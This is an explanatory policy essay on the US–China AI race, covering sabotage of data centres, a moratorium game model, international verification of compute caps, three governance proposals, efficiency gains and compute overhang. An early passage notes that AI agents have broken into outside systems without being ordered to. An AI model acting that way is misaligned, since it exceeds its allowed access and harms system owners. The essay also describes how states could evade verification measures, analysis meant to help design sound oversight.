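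It may also be hard to tell who carried out an act of sabotage. Covert damage to a training run could look like an engineering failure, which lowers the risk of retaliation but also makes the sabotage less effective as a warning. Another country could attack in the hope that a rival would be blamed. AI agents have also broken into outside systems without anyone ordering them to, and a state whose data centre failed after such a break-in would have to decide whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

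Escalation is a greater danger if covert methods fail. A missile strike on a data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states spell out in advance how they would respond at each stage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures might limit the damage from a strike but also make one more likely, since leaders may be more willing to order an attack that kills few people.

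Even a successful strike might not gain much time. Under Gan's square-root assumption about compute and research speed, a project six months from completion would be delayed as follows, if it couldn't replace its lost chips:

| Research compute destroyed | Remaining research speed | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 8.5 months |
| 75% | 50% | 12 months |
| 90% | 32% | 19 months |

A developer that used half its chips to serve customers could lose half its chips and continue its research at full speed by cutting those customers off. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the developer's sites, and disable them again as they were rebuilt. Cyberattacks might be more effective than bombs if they could spoil training runs at many sites at once.

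The location of data centres also affects how easily a rival state could attack them. ChinaTalk reports that three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese customers. An attacker could easily find them, but it would have to attack Malaysia, and one of the three belongs to a company backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital.

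Deterrence by sabotage looks most plausible against a large, slow project at a few known sites, and least plausible against a sudden software advance on chips that are already running. The threat of sabotage could also make AI development more secretive. Emery and colleagues cite Meirowitz, who argues that states prefer to hide their capabilities to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely. Fear of sabotage would give states another reason to hide their capabilities and to keep out the foreign inspectors who could reassure their rivals.

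### Data centres and chip factories in wartime

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes show that ordinary cloud facilities are hard to protect from cheap weapons. They are weak evidence about deterrence by sabotage, because they were part of a wider war, not an attempt to stop an AGI project.

Chip factories are a concentrated target, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Some people hope that this concentration protects Taiwan, because a war would cut off chips that China also needs. Export controls weaken that protection by leaving China with less to lose. After the November rule, TSMC and Samsung began pausing chip shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial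 Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

Losing supply from Taiwan could narrow the American lead in compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 units of compute and expects 10 more from Taiwan next year, while China has 2 and expects 1 more from its own factories. The American advantage would grow from 5 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. If fighting stopped production in Taiwan, the ratio would instead fall to about 3.3 to 1. China's relative gain would be tiny compared with the damage from a war between nuclear powers, so it's unlikely to cause one by itself. The prospect of that gain could matter more if Chinese leaders already wanted to take Taiwan and believed that a permanent American lead in AI would soon make that impossible.

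New factories outside Taiwan would reduce the effect. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which makes the United States less vulnerable to a blockade but may also give it less reason to defend Taiwan.

### When would a moratorium serve both countries?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states might stop racing towards superintelligence without being forced to, contrary to a common assumption. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe.

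If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1, this boost is about 4.5, which raises an equal rival's chance from 50% to 82%.

These are the payoffs to one of two equal states, calculated from the model's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

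| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a joint pause. At C = 4, each does better by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on trust. At C = 10, each does better by pausing, even if its rival races. These incentives change at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9.

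A lead alters these results in a surprising way:

| Leader's chance if both choose the same | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, other races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

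In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal rivals could maintain a joint pause at C = 2. If one had a moderate lead and a 73% chance of winning, both would race, because the weaker state would no longer be willing to pause. With a larger lead, the stronger state would pause and the weaker one would gamble on overtaking it. At a 95% lead, that gamble would succeed about 18% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe would be 2.7% (0.18 × 0.15), compared with 15% if both raced. The model counts compute as part of a state's lead, so chip controls could reduce the danger if they created a very large lead, but could make a joint pause unsustainable if they created a moderate one.

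Making the prize less one-sided helps more consistently. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can maintain a joint pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty also helps, because racing then improves a state's chances less. At σ = 0.2, the limits for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

In this model, one of the states always wins even if both pause, so "pausing" is closer to very careful development than to a ban. Suppose that a real ban gave both states a payoff of 0 and that a state that broke it was sure to win. Breaking the ban would be worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, so equal rivals would keep to it only if C was above 5.7. If they valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 2.3. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on how content each government is with the world as it is, as well as on how much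 it fears a catastrophe.

The model also uses the same figure, 15%, for both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains from it. In reality, some shortcuts might add a lot of speed and little danger. Each state in the model makes only one choice, so it can't pause first and resume if it catches its rival cheating.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence includes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded after that year's summit in Britain. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In polls, most Americans want superintelligence delayed until it is safe, but their government has not adopted that position.

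### What should rivals know about each other?

Emery and colleagues show that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge of capabilities holds only if small leads are decisive. They add luck to the race, so that a state slightly behind can still win.

In the moratorium model, a state gains less from cutting corners when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If luck matters little (σ = 0.02), a state that cuts corners to gain a lead of 0.1 over an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 99%. If luck matters more (σ = 0.5), the same lead raises that chance only to 55%, which is hardly worth a greater risk of disaster.

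Learning how capable a rival is can make a race between states safer or more dangerous. States that find they are far apart compete less, since the leader feels secure and the other has little hope of catching up, but states that find they are close may cut corners on safety to get ahead. When a small lead is enough to win, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit, and it is safer for each state to know only its own capability. When luck plays a larger part, openness is often safer, because only states that are very close still have much reason to cut corners.

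The race between states is more dangerous if the losing state's AI can also cause a disaster. States that are behind take more risks, and each state has less reason to invest in safety when the outcome depends partly on its rival's precautions.

Sharing test results now could calm both the United States and China, because a lead of a few months may not be decisive while progress is steady. During an intelligence explosion, a lead that small could decide the outcome, and results proving that the two countries were level might be the most dangerous ones to share.

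Governments could share information about what they are doing without revealing how capable their models are. In the moratorium model, when the outcome depends on trust, each state will pause if it is confident that the other is pausing. Evidence that a rival's largest data centres were not training a new model would provide some of that confidence, and it need not reveal which country was ahead.

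## Can the need for compute be used to limit the risk?

Inspectors could look for such evidence only because frontier AI needs enormous data centres. The need for chips, which drives the race, may therefore also make it possible to control. If a small group could build AGI on a few dozen chips in a basement, inspectors wouldn't know where to look, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't cover everyone able to build it.

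### Why AGI that needs many chips is easier to control

Only a few organisations can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and such a run is hard to hide. At 30% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, one H100 completes about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 39,000 H100s. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing speed at the end of 2025, they would draw about 42 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes.

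Developers also need other companies to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes, so a government could require the cloud companies to report what their customers do, or to cut a customer off. The chips come from a few designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and a few factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, argues that one government or the other has leverage over all of them. Governments can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than they can stop a researcher from emailing an idea abroad.

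This argument is about who can build AGI and who can stop them. The need for compute doesn't make the finished systems safer or their owners more trustworthy, and some of the race models discussed earlier imply that scarcer compute can make developers less careful.

### Reporting thresholds and caps

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as did the reporting rule in the Biden executive order that Trump revoked.

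Developers can check a run against such a threshold before starting it, because they can calculate its size in advance, while a model can't be tested until it exists. But the size of a run is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both are below the EU's threshold, although DeepSeek's model rivalled the best American ones when it appeared in January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it has to identify them first.

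A cap uses the same measurement to forbid training above a certain size. Mistakes in setting a cap do more harm than mistakes in setting a reporting threshold. A reporting threshold that is too low causes unnecessary paperwork, but a cap that is too low prevents useful AI, and one that is too high may allow the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

### How one state could check another

A country that accepts a cap will want to know whether its rivals obey it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how states could check each other's projects that use thousands of chips for months, while keeping their models, data and code secret.

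Suppose a country declares that one of its data centres trained a model below the cap and that the others only served customers. Inspectors must then confirm that the declared training produced the declared model, and that the model has the properties the agreement requires, such as a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. They must also confirm that the known data centres did only what the country declared, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

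Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks that could cover these tasks:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and states may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
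| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations under legal protection | Depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
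| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several imperfect layers can be strong together. If a violation had a 50% chance of escaping each layer, and the layers were independent, it would escape all six 1.6% of the time. With just the three layers that rely on people, it would escape 12.5% of the time.

For now, those three are the only layers that states could use without much preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from a data centre's internal traffic that it ran only the declared work. Nor has anyone built the tamper-proof server enclosures or the small computing clusters that both sides could trust.

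Two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype network taps, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists what is still missing, including evidence that factories could make enough of these devices in time. A tap that splits the light in a fibre-optic cable may also leave the signal too weak for the chips at the other end.

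*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring only the data centre's connection to the outside world. A device there would record the time and a digital fingerprint of all traffic, and the owner would later have to show that the declared work matches those fingerprints. The design is still only schematic.

Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. During training, chips constantly send one another corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per correction, a full set is about a terabyte. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. Written answers to customers need far less capacity, so the limit would hardly slow them. MIRI's experiments suggest that such limits affect training much more than inference. A cheater might switch to training methods that compress the corrections and exchange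 them only occasionally, but it is uncertain how well those would work at frontier scale.

Random sampling can reduce the compute needed for checking. If trusted computers repeat one in every 1,000 declared jobs, a cheater who disguises 1,000 jobs has a 37% chance of escaping detection. One who disguises 5,000 has less than a 1% chance.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, won't be enough. Some uses of AI may be impossible for any agreement to cover. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks states can verify many kinds of rules, but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

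In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, told Shapira that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence doesn't exist today. Preparing it would take an estimated one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. If both are right, a government that waits for a crisis before it starts building the equipment would be without it for the first year or two.

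### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a slower, jointly supervised path called Plan A. The Institute for Progress would wait for evidence that automated AI research has become dangerous.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
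| What sets the limit | Size of the training run | A ceiling on capabilities, which rises over time | Thresholds for dangerous automated research |
| When it applies | Immediately | Once the two countries agree | Only after a developer crosses a threshold |
| What developers can still do | Run existing models and train small ones | Train stronger models up to the ceiling | Serve customers, build applications and do safety research |
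| How long it lasts | Until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades | Until about 2040 | Not specified |

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need 6.6 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster of that size poses little threat to the ban. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 24 days, which makes the lower threshold much harder to enforce.

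The United States and China would lead the treaty and try to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Approved training runs could use only approved methods, and a new method would be evidence of illegal research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They also accept that the treaty would mean losing the American lead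 in AI and some of AI's benefits.

Plan A would allow much more AI. The two countries would jointly control new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training better models, and both countries would raise the limit at the same rate until AI matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would then spend about a decade using these systems to work on alignment.

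Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for not waiting longer: arms-control agreements tend to collapse, cheaper technology would eventually make cheating easy, and a secret project could catch up using chips inspectors never found. The AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project with the rest would need more than ten years to achieve an intelligence explosion.

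If a country with five million H100-equivalents hid just 1.5% of them, a secret project would still have 75,000, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven weeks. The ten-year estimate therefore depends on the project being far slower at everything else, including the experiments that lead to better methods. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

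In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of adoption. He thinks about a 15% chance of total catastrophe would remain even if it were adopted. If the chance of catastrophe without the plan were 50%, the possibility of adoption would lower today's overall risk by 2 to 7 percentage points. Money is a smaller obstacle than politics, since he expects verification to add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

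Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" because it needs leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring how each country uses its chips, but no procedure for deciding what to forbid. When the governments disagree, their leaders bargain and threaten each other. The essay also argues that China may see no need for the deal if it expects to catch up anyway.

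The same essay warns that the plan would let governments monitor nearly all use of AI at a time when most of the economy runs on it. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. At the earlier estimate of five model copies per chip, that is 500,000 private conversations at once. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work with a much larger share of chips set aside for private conversations, and without its ban on new advanced open-weight models.

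The Institute for Progress doubts that anyone should slow AI yet. It notes that companies are automating more of their research, but that Epoch AI's tests up to August 2026 showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. Under its proposal, a developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, new applications or safety work. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of such pacing outweigh the downsides, so they favour preparations that would be useful anyway, including a fully verifiable data centre and an industry consortium to test verification equipment.

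Of the three proposals, this one would sacrifice the least if automated research turns out to be harmless, but it is hard to enforce. An AI agent designing a new training method uses the same chips and the same kind of calculation as one answering a customer. Inspectors who could only distinguish training from inference would therefore miss much of the research. They would have to know what the agents were working on, and the Institute has not yet specified which research would count as dangerous.

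Scher and colleagues also think waiting is risky. If a developer has already trained a dangerous model, governments must control every place where someone could run it, whereas a ban on training needs to cover far fewer places. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so restrictions that depend on evidence of danger might come too late. The choice between the proposals depends largely on whether the risk of acting too late outweighs the harm of restricting AI that might have been safe.

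Harris considers a treaty unrealistic because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a deadly AI accident, according to Shapira. An agreement made that way would probably use whatever plans and equipment already existed.

### Cheaper training weakens every limit

All these limits assume that dangerous AI will continue to need a lot of compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how that need changes over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper for the same speed and better methods needed fewer operations.

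Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such gains. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more people can afford to produce it. The performance effect is that a given budget produces better AI each year. Developers with the most compute also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually reach new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

Consider a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the capability would take

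10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the same result would take 10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, or about 1,400 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would take 10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 180 H100s. At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour for each H100, the run costs about $185 million today. If chips also double in speed per dollar every two years, the run would cost $2.4 million after three years with threefold efficiency gains, or $300,000 with sixfold gains.

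The capability would drop below the various legal limits after these periods:

| Limit | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Draft treaty's ban, 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Draft treaty's monitoring threshold, 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

A government could lower the limits every year to keep up, but it would have to monitor more and more people. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

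Meanwhile, the largest developers move further ahead. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a constant budget of 10^26 FLOP could in three years produce AI that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today. If its compute also tripled each year, it could produce AI that would take 7.3 × 10^28 FLOP today. Rules for the largest developers therefore cover the newest dangerous capabilities, but only until those capabilities spread to other developers.

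The time before dangerous capabilities spread is valuable if society uses it. A large developer could use a model that is good at hacking to find and repair weaknesses in important software before criminals have anything as capable. Pilz and colleagues caution that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence. They also note that small developers catch up when better performance stops being useful. An AI that could already help someone make a deadly virus would remain dangerous even if a better one existed.

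### Getting the capability without the training run

Capabilities can also spread without anyone repeating the original training. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. Most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can get a model close to the frontier after a similar delay.

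Efficiency gains alone would probably take longer. Suppose a developer has a sixteenth of the leader's training compute, and its compute and the efficiency of its methods both triple every year. Its effective compute would grow ninefold a year, so it would match the leader's current model after ln 16 ÷ ln 9 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar estimate of 13 months from the Institute for Progress. The Institute attributes roughly half of the catch-up to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

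That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because test scores may exaggerate how close the models are. Heffernan also mentions that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models.

If distillation matters this much, a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. Kokotajlo uses this argument to support regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. Distillation would also make a cap on one country's compute less effective than expected from the number of chips alone, unless developers elsewhere stopped providing models to copy.

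Theft would remove the delay. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold and run the stolen model. The draft treaty lets people keep that many chips without monitoring. Its limits would make it hard to train such a model in secret but would do little to stop someone from using a copy.

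Using more compute for each answer can also make up for a smaller training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 times as much inference compute improves answers as much as ten times as much training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^25 FLOP, at 100 times the cost per answer. That would be too expensive for a service with millions of customers, but perhaps not for a terrorist group with one important question.

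Inference is also becoming part of training. A developer can have a model attempt many problems, keep the successful attempts and train on them. Most of that work would look to an inspector like serving customers.

Distributed training is less of a threat so far. The largest successful run on scattered chips used specialised AI chips and reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The essay cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

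Even if such runs never got larger, threefold annual gains in efficiency would let them produce today's frontier capabilities in a little over six years. Small clusters could also evade the draft treaty sooner by working together. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 24 days, if slow connections between the clusters didn't delay them.

### Would limits on compute slow better methods too?

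A cap on compute would also limit the experiments that lead to better methods. In a discussion of Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale compute. If a cap left only the other 10%, efficiency would improve by about 12% a year (3^0.1 = 1.12) instead of tripling. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 42 years to fall below the treaty's ban, instead of 4.2. If 50% of progress depended on large-scale compute, it would take 8.4 years.

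Nobody has established the true share, and it may differ between discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another idea like it could weaken a cap on compute with little warning, and a successful alternative to today's methods might need far less compute from the start.

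This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Another participant in the Plan A discussion wanted stricter rules, under which researchers would not be free to publish more efficient methods. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Plan A tries to slow progress in methods while requiring companies to publish their research, so any breakthrough would also be available to secret projects.

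Another version discussed there would restrict the supply of chips but let research continue. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A instead holds back new methods while the number of chips keeps growing.

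## Does compute built up during a slowdown add danger?

If the number of chips keeps growing while governments restrict AI development, developers could advance very quickly once the restrictions end. Researchers call this a compute overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, measures it by how quickly leading developers could improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to.

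An overhang can build up during a cap on training, because developers keep acquiring chips and could use them for a much larger training run as soon as the cap ends. It can also build up without any restriction, because if someone discovers a much better method, chips already in ordinary use could suddenly run far more capable AI. Lifting a cap gradually would help with chips accumulated under the cap, but not with a surprise discovery.

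Finishing a training run also frees chips, which can then run many copies of the new model. A reader of the AI Impacts essay pointed out that this effect grows with model size, because a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

### Altman's case for building early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that by the time someone first wrote human-level software, there might already be enough computing power to run many fast copies of it. Some people concluded that building AGI early, while chips were scarce, would be safer, because the first AGI would need a large share of the world's chips and further progress would have to wait for factories to make more.

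Altman made this argument in February 2023, writing that an early AGI would probably mean a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Within a year, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to produce more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely doubted he would get the money but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment.

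Altman's plans seem to contradict his argument. He could reply that a developer who immediately uses every new chip to train better models isn't storing any up, so progress stays gradual. But more chips would make a sudden discovery more dangerous, and his argument for building early depended on chips being scarce. The contradiction is a reason to doubt that OpenAI based its decisions on the argument, though the argument could still be correct.

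Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think hardware overhang is a bad argument for racing ahead. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to invent far more efficient methods. Thousands of fast AIs could then run on the same chips. They see a lot of room for such gains, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a human body uses about 100 watts.

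They also doubt that encountering stronger AI sooner would teach people how to make it safe. Their first objection weakens Altman's case more, because it means that scarce chips might not keep a takeoff slow. Even so, the same discovery would be more dangerous with more chips.

### Would progress catch up after a pause?

If governments stopped large training runs for two years and developers then caught up completely, AI would make two years of progress almost at once. If developers instead resumed at the old rate, there would be no jump, and every later advance would arrive two years late. AI Impacts expects something in between. A cap leads to a burst of progress only if it ends suddenly and developers can catch up, so a cap that rises gradually is safer than one with a fixed expiry date. But even a gradual cap could end suddenly if a court struck it down or a government abandoned it after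 a rival's breakthrough.

Developers are unlikely to catch up completely after a pause because they learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 FLOP the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and help build the next models, and a pause would interrupt all of this.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips. Chip makers would then spend less on research and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. One reader disagreed, calculating that if chips became four times as good with each generation, three generations in three years would give 64 times (4^3) as much computing power for the same money. If methods also improved by a factor of 64 and developers became willing to spend eight times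 as much, the first training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times larger (64 × 64 × 8).

That calculation assumes the pause affects only the largest training runs. The essay's author replied that Nvidia's plans surely depend on what it expects its biggest customers to buy. Other readers pointed out that people would keep using existing models, which also takes chips.

Anthropic's finances give each side some support. Its unmet customer demand and non-cancellable contracts suggest that it would keep buying chips for a while after a ban on training. But it agreed to those contracts because it expected much higher revenue, and it might sign few new ones if it couldn't release better models. A pause of a few months would therefore probably do little to the supply of chips, while one of several years could reduce it substantially.

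Money and construction times also limit a sudden catch-up. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, or about $10 trillion. A developer leaving a pause could use existing chips but would have to wait years for a further increase on that scale.

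Historical evidence offers little help with this question. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies, and the group concluded that there were none. A reader objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. *Cruxes for overhang* also doubts that a good historical comparison exists. The ideal case would be a technology that depended on a steadily growing input, like compute, until something outside the field forced a pause.

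### How stored chips shorten a takeoff in Gan's model

In Gan's model, halving a developer's research share lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1, because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing. If the stock stopped growing when the takeoff began, Gan's formulas imply that the takeoff would last 31.7 months even with the original research share. Halting the growth of compute would therefore add more than three times as much time as halving the research share.

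The same growth reduces the value of a pause. In the calculation described earlier, a 12-month pause before the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but only because Gan assumes that no new chips arrive in the meantime. Gan's equations give different results if the stock grows during the pause and then doubles every six months as usual:

| Chips during the 12-month pause | Length of takeoff | Total time, including the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
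|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | 18 months | 75% |
| Stock stays the same | 18 months | 30 months | 40% |
| Stock doubles | 14.4 months | 26.4 months | 46% |
| Stock quadruples | 11.2 months | 23.2 months | 52% |

Chips built up during a pause make it less useful, but the pause still reduces risk. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, so a fourfold increase in chips doubles the speed. The pause then adds about five months of total time instead of 12, and lowers risk by 23 percentage points instead of 35.

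This result depends on how much researchers learn during the pause. Gan assumes that a month of safety research during the pause is as useful as a month during the takeoff. Many people who worry about overhangs think that researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous level, and a pause with a fast rebound leaves less time to study those models. If research during the pause were useless for later models, a pause in which the number of chips quadrupled would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 87%. The pause reduces the risk despite the overhang if a month of research during it is more than about 37% as useful as a month during the takeoff.

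### The "dry tinder" in Plan A

Plan A would allow a far larger overhang than any in that table. Tom Davidson criticised this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), comparing the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The plan largely halts progress in methods around 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, but the stock of chips keeps growing. By Davidson's reading, it grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold in all.

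The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, so it would make the explosion 5^4 = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about 14 hours.

Under Gan's square-root assumption, a 10,000-fold increase makes research only 100 times as fast:

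| If the deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | A one-year explosion takes, if ten times the compute means five times the speed | With the square-root assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

The choice of assumption changes the 2040 result by a factor of about six, but governments would have very little time to react in either case.

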